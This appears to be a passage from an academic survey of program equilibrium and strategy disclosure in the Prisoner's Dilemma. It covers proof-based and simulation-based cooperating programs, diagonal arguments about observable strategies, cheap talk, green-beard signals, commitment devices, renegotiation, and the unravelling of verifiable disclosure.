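FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, as a conditional cooperator should. Barasz and colleagues consider this wasteful, so they construct a stricter program, PrudentBot, which resembles Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a constant defector. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. The test is rough, since a program that cooperated with everyone except constant defectors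 would pass. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies. Philipps doubted that two players so ready to exploit others could trust each other enough to cooperate, but two copies of PrudentBot can each prove that the other will cooperate.

### Simulation that sometimes stops

Running the other program causes an endless loop only if both programs do it. Howard describes a strategy he calls TAT-FOR-TAT, in which a program on a fast computer always has time to work out what a slower opponent will do against it, and then does the same. The slower program gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it should cooperate if it recognises the strategy. The fast program therefore gains by making its text public.

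Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way for two equally capable programs to simulate each other. His program cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

1. Row's program has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it simulates Column's program.
2. The simulated program also has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it simulates Row's program, and so on.
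3. Sooner or later one of the simulated programs stops and cooperates. On average this takes (1 − ε)/ε simulations, which is 19 here.
4. The program that ran this simulation copies the result and cooperates, and so does each program before it, back to Row's. Column's program reaches the same result in the same way, and both get 2.

Oesterheld compares his program to Tit for Tat, with the earlier rounds taking place only inside the simulation.

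A player facing Oesterheld's program does best by always cooperating, as long as ε is below one half. If the player cooperates with probability x, the program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, and the player's average payoff is 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)x, which rises with x. When ε is 0.05, for example, the player averages 2 by always cooperating and 1.1 by always defecting.

The program averages 0.95 against a constant defector instead of 1, because it cooperates 5% of the time. Five such programs in Howard's tournament would score 12.75 each, even if their code differed, and the five defectors would score 9.5 each. A smaller ε would reduce the loss but require more simulation, with an average of 99 simulations at ε = 0.01.

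A program that simulates its opponent, instead of searching for proofs about it, can run a neural network it doesn't understand, and it treats opponents that act alike the same way. But the opponent's program must finish running, and it must not be able to tell a simulation from the real game, or it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the game. According to *Math for AI safety*, supporters of simulation consider it more robust and less mind-bending than the approach based on Löb's theorem.

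With three or more players, each program has to simulate at least two others, and the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting each program control the random numbers that its simulated opponents receive. Every simulation then takes place at an earlier imaginary round, so the process must stop. If all the programs also use the same random sequence, they can sustain a wider range of agreements than if each has its own.

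### How the programs fare against each other

The table shows the average payoff to the program on the left against four kinds of opponent. The reworded copy follows the same rule but has different code. The payoffs are for proof searches that are long enough and an ε of 0.05.

| Program | Unconditional cooperator | Constant defector | Exact copy | Reworded copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
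| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Oesterheld's program | 2 | 0.95 | 2 | 2 |

Two programs can cooperate even if they use different methods. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) covers games between proof-based and simulation-based programs, and he explains the simplest case to Filan. Suppose Row's program looks for a proof that if it cooperates, Column's will too. Column's program either cooperates at once or simulates Row's and copies its move, so the proof is easy to find. Row's program then cooperates, and so does Column's.

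MIRROR remains the exception because it defects against both other kinds of program, whose texts differ from its own, and they have no reason to cooperate with it. Players who can't agree on a text therefore still need to coordinate on whether to judge each other by behaviour, but this leaves much more room for independent choices than matching texts exactly.

### Why mutual defection remains an equilibrium

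Letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If Column submits a program that always defects, nothing in Row's program can change what Column does. Row then gets at most 1, which it can get by always defecting. The same holds for Column, so two programs that always defect are in program equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every equilibrium of the original game in which each player chooses a definite action is also a program equilibrium, played by a pair of programs that ignore their opponents.

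When each player chooses between MIRROR and constant defection, each gets 2 if both submit MIRROR and 1 otherwise, as in the two-player disclosure game. Mutual defection is therefore again only a weak equilibrium. Replacing MIRROR with FairBot gives the same payoffs. A program that cooperated only with constant defectors would undermine this reasoning by rewarding defection, but players have no reason to submit one because it would get 0 whenever it cooperated.

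Oesterheld's program makes mutual defection harder to leave, because the program gets only 0.95 against a constant defector. A player should submit it only if the chance that the other player will also submit it is above ε/(1 − ε), or about 5.3% when ε is 0.05. The choice is then a stag hunt, as it was when revealing a rule lowered a player's payoff.

In a population, a few cooperative programs can be enough to outscore the defectors. A single MIRROR program among nine defectors scores 9, the same as they do, but two copies among eight defectors score 10 each. Howard also argues that a population of only MIRROR programs is secure, since a small group of invaders would do badly and die out.

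Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, including constant defectors, unconditional cooperators, DUPOC and CUPOD. A program's share grew when it earned more than the average. With payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, every population that started from a random mixture ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. When they added two more programs, 97.5% of populations ended in full cooperation. DUPOC alone survived in some populations, but in most it survived alongside unconditional cooperators and a simulating program that cooperates with anyone who would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. In every fully cooperative equilibrium of the eight-program game, each player chooses DUPOC at least one time in nine.

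## Strategies that are seen only in part or merely announced

Programs that read each other's code can reveal everything about how they decide, but they represent only some of the rules a player might follow. A full disclosure would cover what a player does against every strategy the other player could have. *Observable Strategies* (Wärneryd, 2009) proves that no game can allow such disclosure. It also shows that players can cooperate with much less information, as long as they observe it themselves and don't have to rely on what the other player tells them.

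### Why players can't observe every possible strategy

Wärneryd starts with Gauthier's two dispositions, constrained and straightforward maximisation. If players can see which of the two the other has, they can also respond in two other ways, by cooperating with both types or by cooperating only with straightforward maximisers. That makes four dispositions, but the original two don't specify how to treat the new ones. Specifying a response to each of the four gives 16 possible rules, specifying a response to each of those gives 65,536, and every further step adds rules that the earlier ones don't cover.

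An infinite list wouldn't be complete either. Wärneryd shows this with a diagonal argument, a method that goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor.

1. Suppose there is a complete set of strategies, each of which assigns an action to every strategy in the set, including itself.
2. Define a new strategy that treats each strategy in the opposite way to how that strategy treats its own copy. It defects against those that cooperate with their own copies, and cooperates with those that defect against them.
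3. The new strategy assigns an action to every strategy in the set, so a complete set must contain it.
4. But it differs from each strategy in the set in at least one case, namely how it treats that strategy. The set therefore doesn't contain it, which contradicts step 3.

The table applies this to three strategies, including Howard's MIRROR, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. The new strategy reverses the entries in bold.

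| Strategy | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" | Against MIRROR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | **cooperates** | cooperates | cooperates |
| Always defect | defects | **defects** | defects |
| MIRROR | defects | defects | **cooperates** |
| New strategy | defects | cooperates | defects |

Adding the new strategy to the list doesn't help, because the same construction then produces another one that is missing from the longer list.

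The phrase "reveal one's strategy" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies which strategies the players can have. Howard's tournament specifies them by admitting only programs that finish running, which would exclude the new strategy. As a program, it would run its opponent against a copy of that opponent and then do the opposite of what the opponent did, so it would never stop if it met its own copy.

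The proof weakens the case for conditional cooperation less than it might seem to. MIRROR defects against everything except its own copy, so it already has a response to any strategy added to the list, and two players who choose it still have no reason to switch. Wärneryd suggests that this makes the argument for conditional cooperation so compelling, because nobody seems to need to think about the alternatives. He objects that an equilibrium is a claim about the strategies available to the players, so the definition of a game has to include them.

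*Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) endorses Binmore's stronger criticism that games with constrained maximisers make no consistent mathematical sense. Wärneryd's examples suggest that this is overstated, because conditional cooperation becomes consistent once the players see less of each other's strategies.

### Seeing only what kind of strategy the other player has

Suppose strategies fall into two classes, A and B, and each player sees only the class of the other's strategy. A strategy then needs two instructions, one for each class. "CD", for example, means "cooperate with class A and defect against class B". The only four possible strategies are CC, CD, DC and DD.

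In Wärneryd's first example, class A contains only CD. The table shows Row's payoffs.

| Row's strategy | Column plays CD (class A) | CC (class B) | DC (class B) | DD (class B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD (class A) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CC (class B) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| DC (class B) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| DD (class B) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If both players choose CD, each sees that the other belongs to class A, and both cooperate. A player who switches gets 0 or 1 instead of 2, so this is an equilibrium. CD is the only strategy in class A, so a player who sees the class knows the strategy.

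The second example moves CC into class A.

| Row's strategy | Column plays CC (class A) | CD (class A) | DC (class B) | DD (class B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC (class A) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| CD (class A) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DC (class B) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| DD (class B) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Two CD players still get 2 each, and neither gains by switching, although they can't tell CD from CC. Both strategies in class A cooperate with class A. Wärneryd concludes that players need "information about what the opponent plans to do against a cooperator" and don't need to recognise copies of themselves.

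Players who want to cooperate may therefore need to disclose much less than a whole rule, and can keep private, for instance, how they treat defectors. But the private part still affects whether cooperation lasts. In the second example, a player whose partner plays CD loses nothing by switching from CD to CC. If more than half the players in class A made that switch, a defector who met them would average more than 2. Cooperation would then depend on a threat that players cannot see and have no reason to keep. In the first example, the switch is visible and lowers the player's payoff from 2 to 0.

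Mutual defection remains an equilibrium in both games, since no strategy gets more than 1 against DD.

### Announcing a strategy without proof

Wärneryd's players see each other's classes directly. He notes that if they reported their own strategies instead, they would have an incentive to lie. For example, everyone might claim to be a conditional cooperator, and the real conditional cooperators might believe it.

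| | Column's claim is true | Column's claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Row's claim is true** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row's claim is false** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If listeners believe announcements about strategy, those announcements create a second dilemma with the same structure as the original Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who makes a false claim hides their real rule and still gets the benefit of having revealed a better one. Verifiable disclosure doesn't create this second dilemma for cautious players.

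A defector gets 3 from a believer by lying and 1 by telling the truth, so every defector lies. When 90% of claims are true, believers average 1.8 and liars 2.8. When fewer than half are true, believers average less than the 1 they could guarantee themselves by always defecting.

Since both types make the same claim, the listener can't use it to work out which type is speaking. A conditional cooperator therefore ignores the claim and defects, and each player gets 1 again. Neither lying nor telling the truth then gains the speaker anything.

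Game theorists call such messages "cheap talk", meaning they are free to send, don't bind the speaker and can't be checked. *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk* (Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman, 2010) points out that cheap talk adds no new equilibrium to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Talk nevertheless affects what people do. Bachi and colleagues cite an analysis of 37 experiments from 1958 to 1992, in which communication raised the rate of cooperation by roughly 40%. They also cite a study of a television game show in which contestants who volunteered a promise to cooperate were more likely to cooperate, but those who promised at the host's prompting were not. *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?* (2018) reports experiments in which one player could announce an intention before each of eight different games. Participants used the announcements both to coordinate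 and to deceive, and listeners responded to them even in games that simple dominance reasoning can solve.

One explanation is that some people dislike lying, and the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 don't include that dislike. If lying feels worse than losing 1 point, a player who has promised to cooperate does better to keep the promise, whatever the other player does. But people who dislike lying still have to convince others that they do, and a liar can make the same claim.

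Players can also back a promise with money. In the model in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, one player pays to arrange an agreement, and a partner who accepts it and then defects owes compensation. At the payoffs used here, compensation of 1.5 would leave the defector with 1.5 of the 3 points, less than the 2 from cooperating. Players who propose such agreements come to dominate the population if the arrangement is cheap enough and the compensation high enough. This solves the problem only where somebody can make the defector pay, so it is closer to a contract than to an announcement.

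### Green beards

The green beards that Howard mentioned are physical marks, but they can be faked just as claims can. *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* explains that if the mark and the behaviour can evolve separately, defectors with the mark spread, because cooperators help them and get nothing in return. At the payoffs used here, a bearded defector outscores a bearded cooperator by 1 point, just as a liar outscores a believer. According to *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects*, biologists therefore assume that a single gene, or several tightly linked ones, must produce both the mark and the altruism, and they expect green beards to be rare.

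The mark is informative only if it is hard to separate from the behaviour. *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* describes a gene whose protein is both the mark and the means of helping, much as MIRROR's text is both its label and its rule. The protein, on the cell's surface, makes the cell stick to others that have it, and the resulting clumps protect the cells from stress. Even so, cells that don't make the protein reduce the fitness of those that do when the two grow together.

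In slime moulds, cells with matching versions of two genes behave altruistically towards each other. *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* reports that mutants in which one of these genes is inactive cheat in mixed groups if they still have a compatible signal. Faking is therefore possible, but these mutants produce few spores when they develop on their own, which is probably why they don't take over.

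### Blushing and other involuntary signs

The economist Robert Frank (1987) applied a similar idea to human emotions in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, using blushing as an example. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but people who are known to blush are easier to trust. Someone who would feel and show guilt about cheating can therefore get into profitable arrangements that a more composed person can't.

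Frank also reported an experiment, which Bachi and colleagues describe, in which participants talked for 30 minutes before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. They predicted each other's behaviour quite accurately, and about 84% then chose the same action they expected from their partner. Accuracy and cooperation were lower when participants had only 10 minutes to talk. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* reports the opposite result in its title, so a short, casual conversation may not reveal enough.

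Frank's model faces the same evolutionary objection as green beards. If a trustworthy face wins cooperation, a defector with a trustworthy face does best of all. Wärneryd therefore doubts that evolution would favour traits that reliably reveal how their carriers make decisions, and *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* argues that attempts to explain such traits must fail. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* classifies Frank's model as a green-beard explanation because the model relies on a genetic link between the sign and the behaviour.

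Research on smiling partly supports both sides. In the trust game in *Smiling is a Costly Signal of Cooperation Opportunities* (2011), people found it hard to smile convincingly on request, and viewers were more willing to send money to those who managed it. But people playing for higher stakes smiled more convincingly, which suggests that effort can improve the signal. In the model in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity under emotion expression*, most individuals end up hiding their defection behind a cooperative expression if observers always take expressions into account.

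Frank's defenders can reply that a sign can be useful without being perfectly reliable. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports Frank's argument that the more people lose to cheats, the more they will invest in scrutinising others. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this scrutiny could keep imitators in check.

- Some players are cooperators, and the rest are mimics who look like cooperators but always defect.
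- For 0.1 points, a cooperator can examine its partner closely enough to spot a mimic, and it then defects and gets 1 instead of 0.
- If fewer than 10% of players are mimics, examining partners isn't worth 0.1 points. Cooperators stop doing it, and mimics spread.
- If more than 10% are mimics, examining is worthwhile. Cooperators do it more often, and mimics decline.

The two pressures balance when 10% of players are mimics and about 56% of cooperators examine their partners. Mimics never disappear, but nine out of ten players who look trustworthy are trustworthy, and everyone's payoff averages 1.8.

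The evolutionary objection therefore shows only that these signs can't be perfect, not that they can't work. The balance still depends on cooperators being able to examine partners accurately, and with little loss of points, as mimics improve. If examining a partner lowered a cooperator's payoff by more than half a point, cooperators would average less than 1 point by the time examining was worthwhile, and they would die out.

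Another way to defend Frank is to change the game. *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that emotions can act as commitments in assurance games, such as the stag hunt, though not in Prisoner's Dilemmas. A hunter has little reason to fake enthusiasm for the stag, because he would rather catch it than have his partner wait for it alone. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment*, prefer games in which people move in turn. In these games, someone committed to repaying trust can benefit because others then choose to trust them. They acknowledge that this requires people to know who is committed. Their argument explains why an honest sign of commitment would be valuable, but doesn't by itself explain what would keep it honest.

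### Conversations that sometimes reveal a strategy

Bachi and colleagues avoid the problem of lying by studying "real talk", in which anything players learn about each other is true. Both players first fix their strategies. They then talk, and each learns the other's strategy with probability p and otherwise learns nothing. Finally, each acts as its strategy prescribes.

One of these strategies, "nice", cooperates if it learns that the other player is also nice, and defects otherwise. When p is 1, it gets the same payoffs as MIRROR, so it never does worse than constant defection.

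Two nice players can benefit from talking even if they rarely learn anything. If each independently learns the other's strategy with probability p, they average 1 + p, while a defector gets only 1 from a nice player. If they also cooperate with probability q when they have learned nothing, they average 1 + p + q(1 − p), and a defector who meets one of them averages 1 + 2q(1 − p). Defecting is therefore no better as long as q is at most p/(1 − p).

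| Chance of learning the other's strategy (p) | Highest safe q | Both cooperate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 4% | 1.2 |
| 25% | 33% | 25% | 1.5 |
| 40% | 67% | 64% | 1.8 |
| 50% or more | 100% | 100% | 2 |

So full cooperation is possible even if each player has only a 50% chance of reading the other's strategy. In the main example used by Bachi and colleagues, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a one-in-three chance is enough, because mutual cooperation there gives each player 2 points more than mutual defection, instead of 1.

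These players can't choose to conceal anything, so this result doesn't conflict with the earlier finding that trusting strangers makes concealment worthwhile. If concealment were possible, a defector who made himself unreadable would average 1 + 2q, which is 3 when q is 100%. To remove that temptation, q would have to be at most p/(1 + p). When p is 50%, that limits q to one third and lowers the average payoff from 2 to about 1.67.

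Bachi and colleagues assume that both players are equally readable, although they accept that some people are better at hiding their character or at detecting other people's. Suppose two nice players differ in this way and both defect when they learn nothing. If Column has probability r of reading Row, and Row has probability s of reading Column, Row's average payoff is 1 + 2r − s. Being easier to read raises Row's payoff because it makes Column more likely to cooperate. If each player can choose to be completely readable or completely unreadable, the payoffs are as follows.

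| | Column is readable | Column is unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| **Row is readable** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **Row is unreadable** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

Each player now does better by being readable, whatever the other does, and both benefit when both are readable. A player who conceals alone gets 0, because it recognises a nice partner and cooperates, while the partner learns nothing about it and defects. This extra incentive to be readable arises because the nice strategy, like MIRROR, cooperates with copies that can't read it. With a more careful strategy, a player who revealed alone would get 1, as in the original disclosure game.

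### Programs that receive beliefs instead of code

Real talk reveals either the whole strategy or nothing. In a model by Duclaux and colleagues, each program instead receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to every program on a fixed list. The opponent's actual program determines this belief, but different programs can produce the same one. The players can in effect read each other's code if every program produces a belief that assigns it probability 1, and they learn nothing if all programs produce the same belief.

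Every program also has a caution level. A proof-searching program such as DUPOC adds up the probabilities of the listed programs that it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches its caution level. With a total of 70%, for example, it would cooperate at a caution level of 60% and defect at 80%. DUPOC can never lose to a defector when it reads the real code, but here it can, because the opponent may be among the other 30%.

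Duclaux and colleagues prove that information about programs doesn't help if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes a different action. The only outcomes in pure equilibria are then those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Announcements fail for this reason, since a player whose program defects can make the same announcement as one whose program cooperates. Wärneryd's second example avoids the problem even though its classes are coarse, because no strategy in class A defects against another member of the class.

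Their experiments use payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, and the eight programs from their evolutionary simulations. The beliefs give more weight to programs that resemble the opponent's actual program. One version measures resemblance by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently, and the other compares the structure of their code. Transparency is how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity the belief removes on average, as a share of the total. At a transparency of 0.48, a player is about as uncertain as if it had narrowed eight equally likely programs down to three.

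The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution level | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. At a caution level of 80%, with beliefs based on behaviour, every equilibrium is mutual defection when transparency is 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation becomes possible and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycle and both players cooperate about 20% of the time. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

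These figures depend on the eight programs chosen and on an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs, which affects two of the pairings. If the answer is the opposite of what Duclaux and colleagues assume, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues haven't proved that more transparency always allows more cooperation in their model. Bachi and colleagues do prove a result of this kind for real talk when the players' signals are independent.

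The last row of the table matters most for conditional cooperators, who cooperate only if they are certain that the other player will. In this model they need complete transparency, because anything less leaves some doubt. Under real talk, equally cautious players gain from even a small chance of recognition, because they are certain whenever recognition happens.

In this model, the players choose their programs, but a designer sets the level of transparency by controlling what the programs can observe. When increasing transparency from 0.47 to 0.48 moves the players from mutual defection to full cooperation, each player's payoff rises from 0 to 2, so both would welcome the increase. But the designer makes both players more visible at once, so the experiments don't test whether one player would gain by becoming easier to identify while the other stayed the same.

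## Players who disagree about the terms or hold private information

Two players who can read each other's rules perfectly may still fail to cooperate, because they may want different terms. In the examples so far, a cooperative player asked only for as much cooperation as it gave, and both players got 2. But a player can also insist that the other always cooperate while offering to cooperate only part of the time.

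### A demand for unequal terms

Suppose Row commits to cooperating three-quarters of the time with any partner whose rule is to always cooperate with Row, and to defecting against everyone else. If Column accepts, Row gets 2 three-quarters of the time and 3 otherwise, an average of 2.25. Column gets 2 three-quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.5. Column would prefer equal terms, but 1.5 is better than the 1 it would get by refusing.

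Row could ask for more. If Row cooperates with probability x, it averages 3 − x and Column averages 2x. Column gains by accepting as long as x is above one half, so Row can raise its own average almost to 2.5 and leave Column with little more than 1. Unequal terms also lower the players' combined average, which is 3.75 when x is three quarters and 4 when both always cooperate.

If both players make the demand, each requires the other to cooperate constantly but doesn't offer the same, so both defect and get 1. The value of revealing a demand therefore depends on how even-handed players respond to it. Suppose they offer equal terms but accept unequal ones if they have to.

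| | Column is even-handed | Column demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Row is even-handed** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 2.25 |
| **Row demands** | 2.25, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

The choice of which rule to reveal is now a game of Chicken, since the worst outcome for each player is that both demand. Demanding is better if the chance that the other player demands is below one third. If each player demands with probability one third, both demand in one meeting out of nine, and each player's average payoff is about 1.83.

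If even-handed players refuse unequal terms, a demander gets 1 from everyone, and the payoffs are the same as in the original disclosure game. Some even-handed players can accept without making demanding worthwhile, because when nobody else is demanding, a demander averages more than 2 only if over 80% of its partners would accept. But an even-handed player loses half a point by refusing a demander who won't back down, so each would rather have others refuse.

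A player can also refuse only some of the time. Suppose Column's rule is to accept the demand with 80% probability, using a random draw that Row can check before acting. Row then averages exactly 2 by demanding, so it gains nothing from the demand. Column averages 1.4 against a demander, rather than the 1 it would get by always refusing.

### The commitment folk theorem

Equal terms and Row's demand are two of the many agreements that binding, visible rules can support. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) studies commitment devices, which choose a player's action according to which device the other player has chosen. It proves that for any two-player game with finitely many actions, there is a single set of devices that can produce every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs in equilibrium. "Feasible" means that some joint plan, possibly involving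 a lottery, would produce those payoffs. "Individually rational" means that each player gets at least the lowest payoff the other could hold them to, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here.

Their example for the Prisoner's Dilemma is a divorce in which each side can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant, just as revealing was for two conditional cooperators.

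The general proof uses devices that work as follows:

1. Each player submits a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action.
2. If the two plans are the same, the devices add the numbers and drop any whole part. They use what remains to draw an outcome from the plan.
3. If the plans differ, each player takes its fallback action.

Suppose both players submit the plan that gives Row 2.25 and Column 1.5. Their numbers are 0.6 and 0.7, which add up to 1.3, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.3. The plan prescribes mutual cooperation for any remainder up to 0.75, so both cooperate. If Row picks its number uniformly at random, every remainder is equally likely whatever Column picks, so Column can't influence the draw. A player who submits a different plan faces the other's fallback action, defection, and gets at most 1, so neither gains by changing plans.

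The two players' equilibrium payoffs fill a four-sided area with corners at (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5). The commitments are voluntary, because each player can still choose an action without committing to anything.

So the theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not which agreement the players will reach. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that these equilibria require a lot of coordination. They compare the situation to an estate agent's office with a large, possibly infinite, stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine this happening if the two can't talk, but think it fairly likely if they can.

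Talking helps less when the players prefer different contracts. A player who accepts the other's terms gets 1.5 instead of the 2.25 it would get if the other accepted its terms, so both may announce their own terms and wait. By contrast, two players choosing between file formats get 2 each from either format, so neither minds giving way.

One solution is to let chance decide. Kalai and colleagues describe a dispute over something indivisible, such as custody of a child, in which the winner gets 3, the loser gets 2, and both get 0 if they can't agree. Each player puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. One player wins if the numbers match and the other wins if they don't, so a player who picks at random can be sure of averaging 2.5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, drawing lots for the right to make the unequal demand would give each player an average of 1.875. They would do better to agree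 on equal terms. Equal terms are also easy to identify there because the two players are in the same position, but players with different stakes may disagree about which terms are equal.

### Renegotiating after a clash

Players can also prepare in case their demands conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two people whose AI assistants must arrange a meeting. Each person gets 3 if the meeting is in their own favourite slot, 1 if it is in the other person's favourite slot or a third slot, and 0 if the assistants choose different slots.

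Each person might expect the other to submit a flexible program, which chooses its owner's slot unless the other program always chooses its own owner's slot. The best reply is a program that always chooses its owner's slot. If both people reason this way, their programs choose different slots and both people get 0. Reading each other's code doesn't help, because the people have already committed to their programs. The flexible program resembles a type that Philipps calls the "Bully", who is soft with the tough and tough with the soft. He considers this behaviour irrational in a Prisoner's Dilemma but successful in Chicken.

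DiGiovanni and colleagues propose adding a renegotiation step to each program:

1. The programs work out what their original instructions would lead to.
2. If another outcome would be better for at least one player and worse for neither, each program checks whether both name the same improvement.
3. If they do, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their original instructions.

In the scheduling example, both programs could name the third slot. Similarly, two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma whose demands clash could agree to equal terms instead of both defecting.

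A player might worry that if it is willing to renegotiate, the other will demand more. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players lose nothing by being willing to renegotiate up to a certain point, if they expect nobody to punish renegotiation and make some other assumptions about each other's beliefs. At that point, each player gets the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without harming the other. In the scheduling example, that payoff is 1 for each player.

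The guarantee does little for players in the full Prisoner's Dilemma, because one efficient outcome gives a player 0. If the only terms on offer were equal cooperation and the three-in-four demands, each player would be guaranteed 1.5, more than the 1 each gets when their demands clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players may get no more than the guaranteed payoffs, so they could still fail to reach equal terms.

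### The advantage of revealing first

When only equal terms were available, two conditional cooperators both benefited from revealing their rules in turn, and each might have preferred the other to begin. If unequal terms are possible, each has a reason to go first. If Row reveals an irrevocable demand before Column has chosen a rule, Column's best reply is to accept, so Row gets 2.25 and Column 1.5. Kalai and colleagues trace the idea that players can gain from commitment to Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s. A player might, for instance, hand the decision to an agent with instructions that the player can't withdraw.

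Before Row makes a demand, Column can commit to refusing unequal terms. If Row knows this, Row will offer equal terms, because that brings Row 2 points and demanding unequal terms brings 1. But Row must learn of Column's commitment before committing to a demand. After that, Column loses half a point by refusing and doesn't change Row's demand.

Two players committed to refusing unequal terms get 2 each when they meet, while two committed to demanding them get 1 each. A player can therefore adopt a policy of refusal long before it knows who its partners will be, without risking a clash with others who have the same policy. So committing early to refusal does more than move the race between demanding and refusing to an earlier stage.

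The players could also exchange rules simultaneously, for example in sealed envelopes. Row's demand then can't influence Column's choice of rule, which removes the advantage of going first. But if even-handed players accept unequal terms, the players are back in the game of Chicken.

Some evidence suggests the advantage depends on what the players negotiate about. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), two agents negotiated contracts for a board game, and the same agent always opened. That agent secured around 60% of the points when the contracts allocated points, even on boards that didn't favour it, but the shares were close to equal when the contracts allocated tiles, even on boards that did. Because the same agent always opened, something else about its role might explain the 60%.

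Moving first can also give away information. Matsuno describes a result by Esther Gal-Or (1987) about two firms that choose how much to produce, one after the other. If both are equally well informed about the market, the leader generally does better. But if the leader knows more, its output reveals some of that knowledge to the follower, and moving first can be a disadvantage.

### Why silence can look like bad news

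Players may have private information about facts, such as a product's quality or an army's strength, as well as about their own rules. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argues that if such facts can be proved, almost all players will have to reveal them, not just those with good news.

His example is a seller of closed boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number in each box. It can say as little as it likes but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and enforce a guarantee. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number, even if it has no competitors.

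Game theorists call this process "unravelling", and it is easiest to follow with three sellers whose boxes hold 90, 50 and 10 apples:

1. If nobody labels a box, buyers expect 50 apples in each. The seller with 90 gains by labelling.
2. Buyers now expect an average of 30 apples in the two unlabelled boxes, so the seller with 50 labels too.
3. Only the box with 10 apples is left, and buyers know what its missing label means.

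Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that any withheld information is very unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything relevant. In another Nash equilibrium, the buyer ignores every report, but Milgrom excludes it because a buyer who received useful information would have reason to act on it.

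Unravelling also affects players who would accept unequal terms. Such a player might want to reveal that it cooperates on equal terms but conceal that it would settle for less. Players who always refuse unequal terms have reason to prove this, because the proof protects them from demands. If they all prove it, a player who says nothing about unequal terms reveals that it would accept them. That player could then expect a demand and get 1.5. It would do better to refuse unequal terms too, if it could prove this before its partner committed.

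Unravelling is complete only if several conditions hold. One is that the audience knows the player has the information. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller tests a product, but the test is sometimes inconclusive, so a seller with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one with no result. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0, and the test is inconclusive 20% of the time. The silent sellers are then the 40% with a bad result and the 20% with no result, so buyers value their products at about 17 instead of 0.

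Milgrom notes that his result holds only if the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports only the most favourable ones.

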